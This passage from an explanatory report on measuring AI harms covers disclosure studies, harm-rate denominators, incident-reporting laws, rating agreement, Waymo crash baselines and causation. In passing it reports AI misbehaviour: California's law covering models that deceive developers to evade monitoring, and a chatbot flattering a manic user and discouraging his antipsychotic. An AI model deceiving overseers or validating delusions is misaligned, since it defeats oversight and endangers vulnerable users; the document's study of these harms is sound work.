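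A company's warnings might also match many incidents simply because it listed every risk its lawyers could think of. To check this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. Chance alone would have matched 29% of social system harms to an earlier warning, but only 1% were actually matched, so companies do leave these harms out. For system failures, chance would have matched 54%, and 62% were actually matched. This fairly small difference suggests that much of the apparent foresight about system failures comes from broad warnings that would fit almost anything.

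Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents without a relevant warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share hardly changed, and has been 96% since the start of 2024.

But the filings are nearly useless as a record of harm. They describe possible risks, and companies seldom update them after an incident. In the 845 cases where a company had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, it left the passage unchanged in 45% and made only general edits in another 44%. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. They may have acknowledged others elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it published its assessment of its models' break-ins. The study also leaves out companies that had no SEC filings, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

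Allmendinger and colleagues concluded that disclosure should cover impact as well as financial risk, or that public authorities should fine companies for social harms so that investors care about those harms. Either change would produce more warnings that products may harm people, but the warnings would not show how many people have been harmed.

### When incidents double and use triples

Suppose a homework tutor has 10 million conversations with children in its first year, and 20 of them lead to recorded incidents. In its second year there are 40 incidents in 30 million conversations. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 2 per million conversations to about 1.3.

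The denominator of a harm rate is the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows this number. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, called the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field, because a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems are failing more often, that people are reporting more, or that more people are using the systems.

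Mengesha and colleagues separated the same influences, which fit into a simple equation:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody records

In the tutor example, recorded incidents doubled and uses tripled. Harms per use therefore changed by a factor of 2/(3*s*), where *s* is the new share of harms recorded divided by the old share.

| What happened to the share of harms recorded | Value of *s* | Change in harms per conversation |
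|---|---|---|
| It doubled after a famous lawsuit | 2 | Down by two thirds |
| It stayed the same | 1 | Down by one third |
| It fell by a third | 2/3 | No change |
| It halved as journalists lost interest | 1/2 | Up by one third |

So a denominator is necessary but not enough. A rise from 20 recorded incidents to 40 could come from a tutor that has become much safer or more dangerous, depending on how many cases people missed each year. If the same share of cases was recorded in both years, twice as many children came to harm in the second, even though each conversation was less likely to cause harm. A parent choosing a tutor would care mainly about the rate, but a health ministry would have to consider the total as well.

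Mengesha and colleagues applied the calculation to real data, estimating that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that things were getting worse on both counts. In most of the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive.

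Even those odds may be generous, given the data behind them. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning, along with grades for its own models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers applied that share to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot, and extended the grades in much the same way. The improvement in the rate is therefore OpenAI's assessment of its own models, applied to the whole industry. Because the graded conversations were difficult, the 60% may also be too high for ordinary ones. The researchers acknowledged that these were simplifying assumptions, and there was probably no better public data.

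### Choosing a denominator

Self-driving cars are the main exception. Santoro pointed out that American regulators can calculate crashes per mile driven, because mandatory crash reports, vehicle registers and data from the cars supply both figures. Regulators can then compare crash rates across companies, places and years.

In hiring, it is not easy to tell what to count. Almost all of America's largest companies use software to track job applications, but a regulator cannot work out from the number of companies how often the software wrongly rejects people. She would need the number of individual decisions it influenced, which employers do not have to disclose. For deepfakes, the denominator of the harm rate could be the number of fake videos, the number of people who saw them or the number of situations in which one could do damage.

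Counting harms is even harder in health care, although hospitals keep better records than almost anyone. Santoro described three possible denominators for a rate of harm. A hypothetical hospital illustrates how much the choice matters. In one month, its AI software runs during 10,000 patient encounters and produces 2 million outputs, such as risk scores recalculated all day. Doctors respond to 5,000 of its recommendations, and ten patients suffer an adverse outcome that may have involved the software.

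| Denominator | Number in a month | Rate of adverse outcomes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output of the model | 2,000,000 | 5 per million | Nobody sees most of the outputs |
| Every recommendation to which a clinician responds | 5,000 | 2 per thousand | Most hospital records do not identify these decisions |
| Every patient encounter in which AI is active | 10,000 | 1 per thousand | Trivial uses count as much as important ones |

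A provider would prefer the first rate, which it could halve by making the software recalculate its scores twice as often. The third is the easiest to estimate from existing records, but a hospital could dilute it by using AI for low-risk tasks, such as editing the notes of patients with sprained ankles.

The second denominator seems the best for most purposes. It counts the moments when the software could change a patient's care, and Santoro thought that better record-keeping would make it measurable. But it does not work for failures of omission. If software meant to warn of blood poisoning gives no warning, there is no recommendation and no response, so the most dangerous kind of mistake adds nothing to the denominator. For these failures, a regulator would do better to use the number of patients the software was monitoring.

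Santoro also argued that hospitals should break down any such rate by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 encounters involved insured patients and 1,000 uninsured, and that each group had five of the adverse outcomes. The overall rate of 1 per thousand would hide rates of about 0.6 for the insured and 5 for the uninsured. With only five cases in each group, the regulator would want several more months of data before accusing anyone. To establish that the software caused the outcomes, the regulator would also have to compare these rates with those for patients treated without it.

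### What chat logs measure

Chatbot companies keep logs of their users' conversations, so they have the totals needed to turn counts of harm into rates, which everyone else lacks. Some have begun to publish figures from these logs.

OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by December 2025. At those rates, the first group would include nearly 1.3 million people a week and the second nearly 600,000.

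These counts don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. A man who tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself may have made the plan long before he opened the app. The conversation may have made him worse, helped him or made no difference, and the company generally does not find out what he did next. The signs also miss some people who come to harm, such as someone who sounds cheerful after a chatbot has convinced them of a false medical theory.

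Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately, as OpenAI warned. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that recognises 90% of them, and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, will find 900 real cases and raise about 999 false alarms. The company would report 0.19% when the true rate was 0.1%, and more than half of the people it flagged would not have the signs. A slightly stricter detector could easily give a figure below the true rate.

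The 0.15% is closer to a measure of exposure, since it describes how often people bring a dangerous problem to a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues used it that way in their main estimate. But the AI Incident Database had an entry based on OpenAI's statement, and the software the researchers used to find cases of harm in the database counted the users in that entry as harmed. The software's count of harms rose from two in 2024 to between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. This increase came largely from the entry on OpenAI's published statistic and one other general report, so it does not show a trend in harm.

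In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used privacy-preserving methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for what they called disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation would leave a user with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that were not really his own, or acting against his own values. One example is a chatbot that enthusiastically confirms a user's belief that people are persecuting him. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations but were much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

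The researchers had the text of the conversations but mostly could not observe what happened in users' lives, so they were mainly measuring potential harm, or hazards in the OECD's terms. In some conversations, users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which is a good reason not to rely on customer satisfaction as a measure of harm.

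Press databases record people who came to harm but not how many others used the same system safely, while company logs contain every conversation but hardly any outcomes. Getting both kinds of information would mean following a sample of users over time, with their consent, and comparing them with similar people who do not use the product. That would be slow and expensive, and some users would reasonably refuse. Sidhu and colleagues noted that attackers can sometimes identify people in a company's data even after the company has removed their names.

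The companies also decide what to look for, and may change their methods from year to year without explaining how. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a lower figure reflected a safer model or a less sensitive detector. Automatic monitors also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cited a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those incidents were presumably ordinary technical faults, which are easier to detect than a user's slow loss of contact with reality.

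### Who has to report, and to whom

Lawmakers have started to require companies to report incidents. The EU and California have such requirements, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add another from 2027. Each applies only to incidents that the law defines as serious.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
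| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours (to an appropriate authority) if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state of New York | 72 hours, according to the governor's announcement in December 2025 |

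Frontier models and models with systemic risk are roughly the most powerful ones, so three of these rules apply to only a few companies. Article 73 could apply much more broadly because it covers high-risk systems, which include many that employers, banks and hospitals use.

Published accounts disagree about when Article 73 takes effect. Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected it to apply from August. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. Those sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

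Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the new timetable does not postpone it. On a literal reading, the duty to report has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A hiring program on sale today could remain exempt for years if its provider does not significantly change its design.

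The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley noted. It did change the rules for high-risk systems, which the AI Act requires providers to monitor after sale. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plans, but will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility but makes it more likely that two companies will count the use of similar products differently, which could affect the denominators of harm rates.

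Outsiders will see little of what companies report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reports under the AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and neither American law requires the authorities to disclose individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also listed China and South Korea. The two papers may disagree partly over what counts as incident reporting, since the Chinese rule Wei and Heim described requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, and content can be illegal without harming anyone.

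Even if all these laws had been in force, Google would probably not have had to report either of the two Alphabet cases from November 2024. The student whom Gemini told to die was not injured, as far as anyone knows, and a loss of traffic to Turkish news sites is not the kind of disaster that the American laws are meant to cover.

### Getting people to report

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and railways, to see what might work for AI. They compared the reporting systems on seven points: their purpose, who reports to whom, which types of incident they cover, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report.

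The design of an incident-reporting system depends largely on its purpose. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies accountable for them, but few do both well. Engineers describe their own errors more candidly when the people reading the reports can't punish them, but a regulator can't punish a company without knowing which one was involved.

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, asked the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate them, to run its voluntary reporting scheme. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to penalise anyone. The scheme has collected more than 2 million reports since 1975. Railways copied it with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubted that AI would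 follow aviation's example, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

They also recommended collecting near misses, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. For an AI company, a near miss might be a chatbot recommending a dangerous drug dose to a nurse who recognized the mistake. A hundred such reports could reveal the fault before it caused a death.

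Voluntary reports are much less useful for comparing products. If one company's staff report 1,000 near misses and another's report 50, the first company may have a worse product or more honest staff. A standard that penalised high numbers would lead staff to stop reporting. For serious harm, an effects-based standard needs compulsory reports with clear definitions, since companies take advantage of vague ones. Wei and Heim cited research on American laws about data breaches, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in states with this exemption did not report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

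Liability gives companies another reason to keep quiet about incidents, because a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone could help the victim's lawyer. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looked back on eight years of building the AI Incident Database and admitted that companies had not shared incidents as he had hoped. He advised companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liabilities, and governments to begin with security incidents, which are politically easier because authorities and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades.

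This is sensible advice for making products safer in the current legal climate. But following it would leave regulators without most of the data they need to apply an effects-based standard, because records of harm would stay in the companies' files and public reports would mainly cover attacks on AI systems.

None of Wei and Heim's seven points concerns how much people use a system, so a regulator could follow all of their suggestions and still be unable to calculate a rate of harm. Requiring companies to report use may be the easier reform. Monthly counts of conversations or screened job applications are commercially sensitive, but a company can report them without admitting that anything went wrong, which it cannot do when it reports an injury. The regulator could keep the exact figures confidential and publish only the rates. It would still have to find the injuries, but it could distinguish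 a product with 40 incidents in 30 million conversations from one with 40 incidents in 30,000.

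## Setting a threshold for harm from AI

A regulator who knows that a homework tutor led to 40 recorded incidents in 30 million conversations still has to decide whether that is too many. A threshold is the level of harm above which a standard requires a response. Setting one requires choosing which harms count, how to grade their severity and what to compare them with. The ICRC's 5% limit on hospital deaths, for example, covered only patients who reached a hospital, gave every death equal weight and used ordinary weapons as its baseline.

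The right threshold also depends on the response. A low threshold is reasonable for making a company file a report, which takes little effort, but the threshold for withdrawing a product that many people find useful should be much higher.

### What companies have to report

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so one death is enough. Going by the wording, one breach of a duty that protects fundamental rights is also enough, such as a hiring program unlawfully rejecting one woman because of her sex.

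California's SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

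Developers have to report any *critical safety incident*, a broader term that covers harm from such a catastrophe. It also covers any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Even if nobody is injured, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

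New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that largely replaced its definitions with California's.

| Rule | What triggers it | Event, total or rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, serious incident | One death, or one of the other listed harms | Single event |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | One injury from a loss of control, or certain acts of deception | Single event |
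| SB 53, catastrophic risk | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Total within one incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as SB 53 | Single event, or total within one incident |

None of these definitions uses a rate, and none adds up harm across incidents. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in a year through 60 separate conversations. The total is above 50, but each incident involves only one death, and encouraging suicide is not on California's list of conduct. Under the AI Act, each death could be a serious incident by itself. If the same chatbot's bad advice cost a million people $20 each, probably neither law would require a report.

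A single-event trigger is easy to apply because nobody needs to know how often people use the product. But popular products will set it off more often than obscure ones, even when the popular ones are safer per use. This does little damage if the trigger only leads to a report, but a great deal if it leads to a ban.

European law on medical devices already has a reporting requirement based on rates. Article 88 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers must state in advance how often they expect such incidents. If a maker of scanning software expected one minor error in 1,000 scans and found one in 500, it might have to report the change even though no single error would need reporting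 on its own.

### Two experts and ten incidents

People who read the same account of an incident may disagree about whether the harm was serious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how much they disagree. The tracker uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database and to rate the severity of ten types of harm in each. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents under the same instructions, which produced 100 pairs of severity ratings.

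The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement of one step on the scale costs 1, two steps cost 4 and three steps cost 9. It then compares the total with what would result if the same ratings were paired at random:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts' kappa for severity was 0.31, which is conventionally rated only "fair". Their weighted disagreement was therefore 69% of what chance would produce.

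Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so a value of 0.31 does not mean that the experts agreed on 31% of the ratings. Suppose two raters both find no harm in 90 cases out of 100, and each finds minor harm in 5 cases where the other finds none. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce almost the same result, and kappa is slightly below zero. The value of 0.31 does show that the experts were poor at picking out the same cases as severe, which they would need to do for a threshold to work.

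The sample was also very small. The 100 pairs came from only 10 incidents, so an expert who misunderstood one report could have got ten ratings wrong. With only two reviewers, nobody can tell whether the scale was unclear or one of them was unusually strict. The true level of agreement could easily be much higher or lower than 0.31.

Several language models agreed with the experts' severity labels at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other. But the experts had settled on those labels after discussion, which made them easier to match than the experts' original ratings. If one expert rates a harm 1 and the other 3, they may settle on 2. A model that answers 2 then agrees perfectly with the label, even though the experts' own ratings were two steps apart.

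Models can also agree with people without being reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly beat the human level on severity, yet it was the least consistent model tested. Across three runs on the same incidents, its consistency averaged 69% over the tracker's five classifications, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a consistent model can make the same error every time. If the experts and the models all gave too little weight to slow financial losses, they would agree with one another and still be wrong.

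MIT concluded that models are a workable way to classify incidents in bulk, and it plans a larger study. Using models this way seems reasonable for spotting broad trends, but an authority should not fine a company because a model rated an incident 4 instead of 3.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and that analysts should rank harms instead. People may well agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than a misleading advertisement without agreeing that it is 50 times worse. Ranking avoids this false precision and helps an authority decide what to look at first. But the authority can't use a ranking alone to decide when to act, because the order would stay the same if every harm fell by half.

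### Measures without limits

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 computing papers and extracted 791 measures of qualities such as whether AI systems are fair, private or trustworthy. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of where to set the threshold.

Most of the criteria concerned fairness and required some kind of equality between groups. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so practitioners use rules of thumb. Under one of the best known, the selection rate for a disadvantaged group must be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If a hiring program advances 50% of men, it has to advance at least 40% of women.

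The result can depend on which outcome the regulator counts. Suppose a bank's software approves 98% of applicants from one group and 90% from another. The second group's approval rate is 92% of the first's, which passes if the limit is 80%. But the software rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be refused. The choice to count approvals matters more here than whether 80% is the right limit.

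Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users later experienced. One measure, for example, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. This measures a hazard, and nobody can set a sensible limit on it without knowing how many people read the sentences and what happened to those people. None of the papers discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring, although many harms build up gradually.

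The search covered papers published up to August 2023, with some later additions, so it largely predates current chatbots and agents. It also left out unpublished limits that companies may use internally. Still, a legislator looking for a numerical threshold in this literature would mostly not have found one.

### Human drivers as the baseline

Driverless cars are the best case for studying baselines, because researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It and its competitors must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but only Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage.

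In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, the company's own researchers (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covered 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025.

| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77 to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80 to 93% lower |
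| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78 to 100% lower |

To build the human benchmark, the researchers started with police-reported crashes in the four counties where Waymo drove most. They counted the vehicles in those crashes, rather than the crashes themselves, and divided by the miles people drove there. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Comparing Waymo's cars with the one-in-200 rate would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

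The benchmark also has to allow for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers in its public safety data. By June 2026 the company had driven 271 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

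Crash rates also depend on place and time. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, so a national average would be unfair in both cities. Rates also rise steeply between midnight and 4 a.m., when Waymo does a larger share of its driving than people do. Scanlon and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the places and hours in which Waymo operated, which raised the benchmark by 41% to 71%, depending on the type of crash. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 69 to 75%.

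These adjustments favour Waymo, but they are reasonable, and the cars would still look much safer without either one. The more serious worry is that Waymo conducted the study itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

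IIHS found a smaller reduction, 68%, for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Companies report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so its researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. They classed only 22% of the crashes they examined from all companies as reportable, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted 50% more, the reduction would have been 52%.

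The result also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog USA (2026), a transport news site, noted that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the city's drivers report fewer minor crashes than drivers elsewhere, the human rate will look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

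*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems, compares the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that keep their mileage private. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but they cannot show how safe the cars are, because a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change the existing level of safety on the road, and the existing drivers include drunk ones. A rate for sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to calculate, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

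Suppose, as a made-up example, that impaired drivers account for 2% of miles and a third of injury crashes. Unimpaired drivers then have 68% as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. A car that is 82% safer than the average driver is still 74% safer than unimpaired drivers, but a car that is only 20% safer than average is about 18% more dangerous than they are. Whether a regulator approves the second car could therefore depend on which baseline it uses.

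It seems right to compare a taxi service with the trips it replaces, and few passengers would otherwise have travelled with a drunk taxi driver. But some might have driven home drunk themselves. Data on crashes by human taxi drivers would help, but Waymo says there is no suitable public source.

A system can be safer than the baseline without being safe enough. Waymo states that its comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, which it assesses separately before releasing each version of its software. Regulators could set the threshold at the human rate, at half of it, or at whatever the best competitor achieves, but zero would not be sensible. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, where about 58 would be expected at the human benchmark rate. A rule that banned a car after one such crash would have removed Waymo's cars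 while leaving human drivers, who have these crashes more often, on the road.

### How many miles without a death?

People most want a threshold to prevent deaths, but deaths are the hardest harm to test for. By the rule of three, a company whose cars have driven *n* miles without a death can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* deaths per mile. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. That limit is slightly stricter than the rate for American drivers, who have had between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

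In 2016, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported their result as 275 million miles of driving for a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before a company released its cars, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or longer to drive enough miles.

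A company that has had a death can still pass, but it has to drive further.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

The test is hard to pass even for very safe cars. A car with a true rate of one death per billion miles, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one death in its first 300 million miles. If a car is only 20% better than the limit, a company would need to drive more than 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving it is better. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

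Starting with other evidence, such as simulations and engineering checks, can reduce the number of miles a company must drive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) provides formulas for how far a company must drive if it is already partly confident that the car meets its safety goal, and how much further it must drive after a death. These formulas are useful, but somebody has to justify the initial confidence, and the company is likely to be more confident than the regulator.

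Another way is to count serious injuries, which are far more common than deaths. The human benchmark in Waymo's cities is 0.21 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, so a car could show that it was below this rate after about 14 million miles without such a crash. This assumes that a car that prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths, which is plausible, but a car could avoid ordinary collisions very well and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

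Both approaches also assume that the product stays the same. Waymo combines miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too little data for each version. Strictly, a new version has no record. The same is true of each new version of a chatbot whose provider updates it every few weeks.

A threshold therefore needs a rule about uncertainty. A new company that has driven 10 million miles without a death could still have a true rate of up to 30 deaths per 100 million miles. If the company has to prove that its car is below the limit, it won't be able to carry passengers for years. If the regulator instead has to prove that the car is above the limit, a car 20 times as deadly as a human driver might stay on the road until several people had died. A cautious regulator might let the company run a small fleet and expand it as the upper bound on its death rate falls.

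### Harms without an injury scale

A crash investigator can grade injuries using the categories on a police form, which run from no injury to death, but no such form exists for disinformation or lost autonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types and 69 sub-categories, drawing on more than 1,500 cases in the AIAAIC Repository. A list like this helps evaluators decide which harms count. Grading them is harder, and the paper acknowledges that intangible and indirect effects are difficult to quantify.

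Researchers can measure the effects of disinformation up to a point. Suppose they show a fake video to 1,000 people and a harmless one to another 1,000, and 14% of the first group and 10% of the second then believe a false claim about a candidate. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 7. The researchers could use the effect of a misleading newspaper article as a baseline for comparison.

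The severity of the harm from a video that misleads voters is hard to grade. If it misleads 20,000 voters, it might change the result of an election decided by 5,000 votes but would make no difference in a landslide, even though the voters are equally misled in both cases. A regulator who grades the harm by the election result is therefore measuring something that depends mostly on the other votes. A regulator who grades it by the number of people misled has to treat a trivial rumour the same as a lie about where to vote if both mislead the same number. None of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concerned political or civic harm.

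Lost autonomy is even harder to measure. Many existing measures ask people whether they feel in control, but someone who has handed over his decisions to a chatbot may feel perfectly in control. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Another common measure is how often users accept a system's suggestions, but a high rate may mean that they depend on the system or only that its suggestions are good.

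Researchers could test for undue influence by asking people to make a decision, showing them chatbot advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and counting how often they abandon a correct answer. People also follow bad advice from doctors and friends, so the same experiment with human advisers would provide a baseline. If people gave up correct answers 30% of the time for a chatbot and 15% of the time for a human expert, that would be good evidence of undue influence, at least in the short term. It would not show whether a year of use had made them worse at thinking for themselves, which is what most people who worry about autonomy have in mind.

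For some of these harms, lawmakers can prohibit a particular output instead of using a scale, as the EU did with nudification. A ban on fake messages that give voters the wrong polling date needs no estimate of how many people believed them. Such bans work when almost every instance is wrong, but not for a chatbot that gradually makes its users more dependent. A little reliance is harmless, so the regulator would have to choose a point at which it becomes too much. That choice would be largely arbitrary until somebody has followed users for long enough to know how different amounts of reliance affect them. A sudden rise in measured reliance could still be a good reason to investigate.

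## Attributing harm to a system, its maker or its user

A rate of harm above the threshold does not prove that the product is to blame. If 60 users of a chatbot kill themselves in a year, some or all of them might have done so without it. Attribution means establishing that a system caused a harm, and which party's conduct accounts for it. That involves three separate questions:

- Can this kind of system cause this kind of harm? Lawyers call this general causation.
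- Did the system cause the harm in this case? This is specific causation.
- Whose conduct accounts for the harm?

Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but a particular smoker's tumour may have come from the asbestos he worked with. Even if cigarettes caused it, a court would still have to divide responsibility between the company that sold them and the man who smoked them.

### Why a chatbot is harder to examine than a bullet

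A chatbot's provider may change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters between two of a user's conversations in the same week, and only the provider's records show which version he was using. This makes a chatbot's effects harder to test afterwards than a bullet's, because an examiner can fire a hundred more bullets from the same batch.

The chatbot's replies also depend on the user. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, described a British man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He talked at length to ChatGPT, which told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic. The transcript he gave his doctors contains no request for flattery, but Shah and Morrin pointed out that he might have made one in a chat they had not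 seen. They could not tell whether ChatGPT flattered him by default or because he had asked it to.

An investigator could send the man's messages to several versions of the model and compare the replies. This works well for a single message. But in a long conversation, a different early reply would have led him to write something else, so the comparison becomes artificial after a few exchanges. This is a serious limitation because *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes the danger as developing over days or weeks of use.

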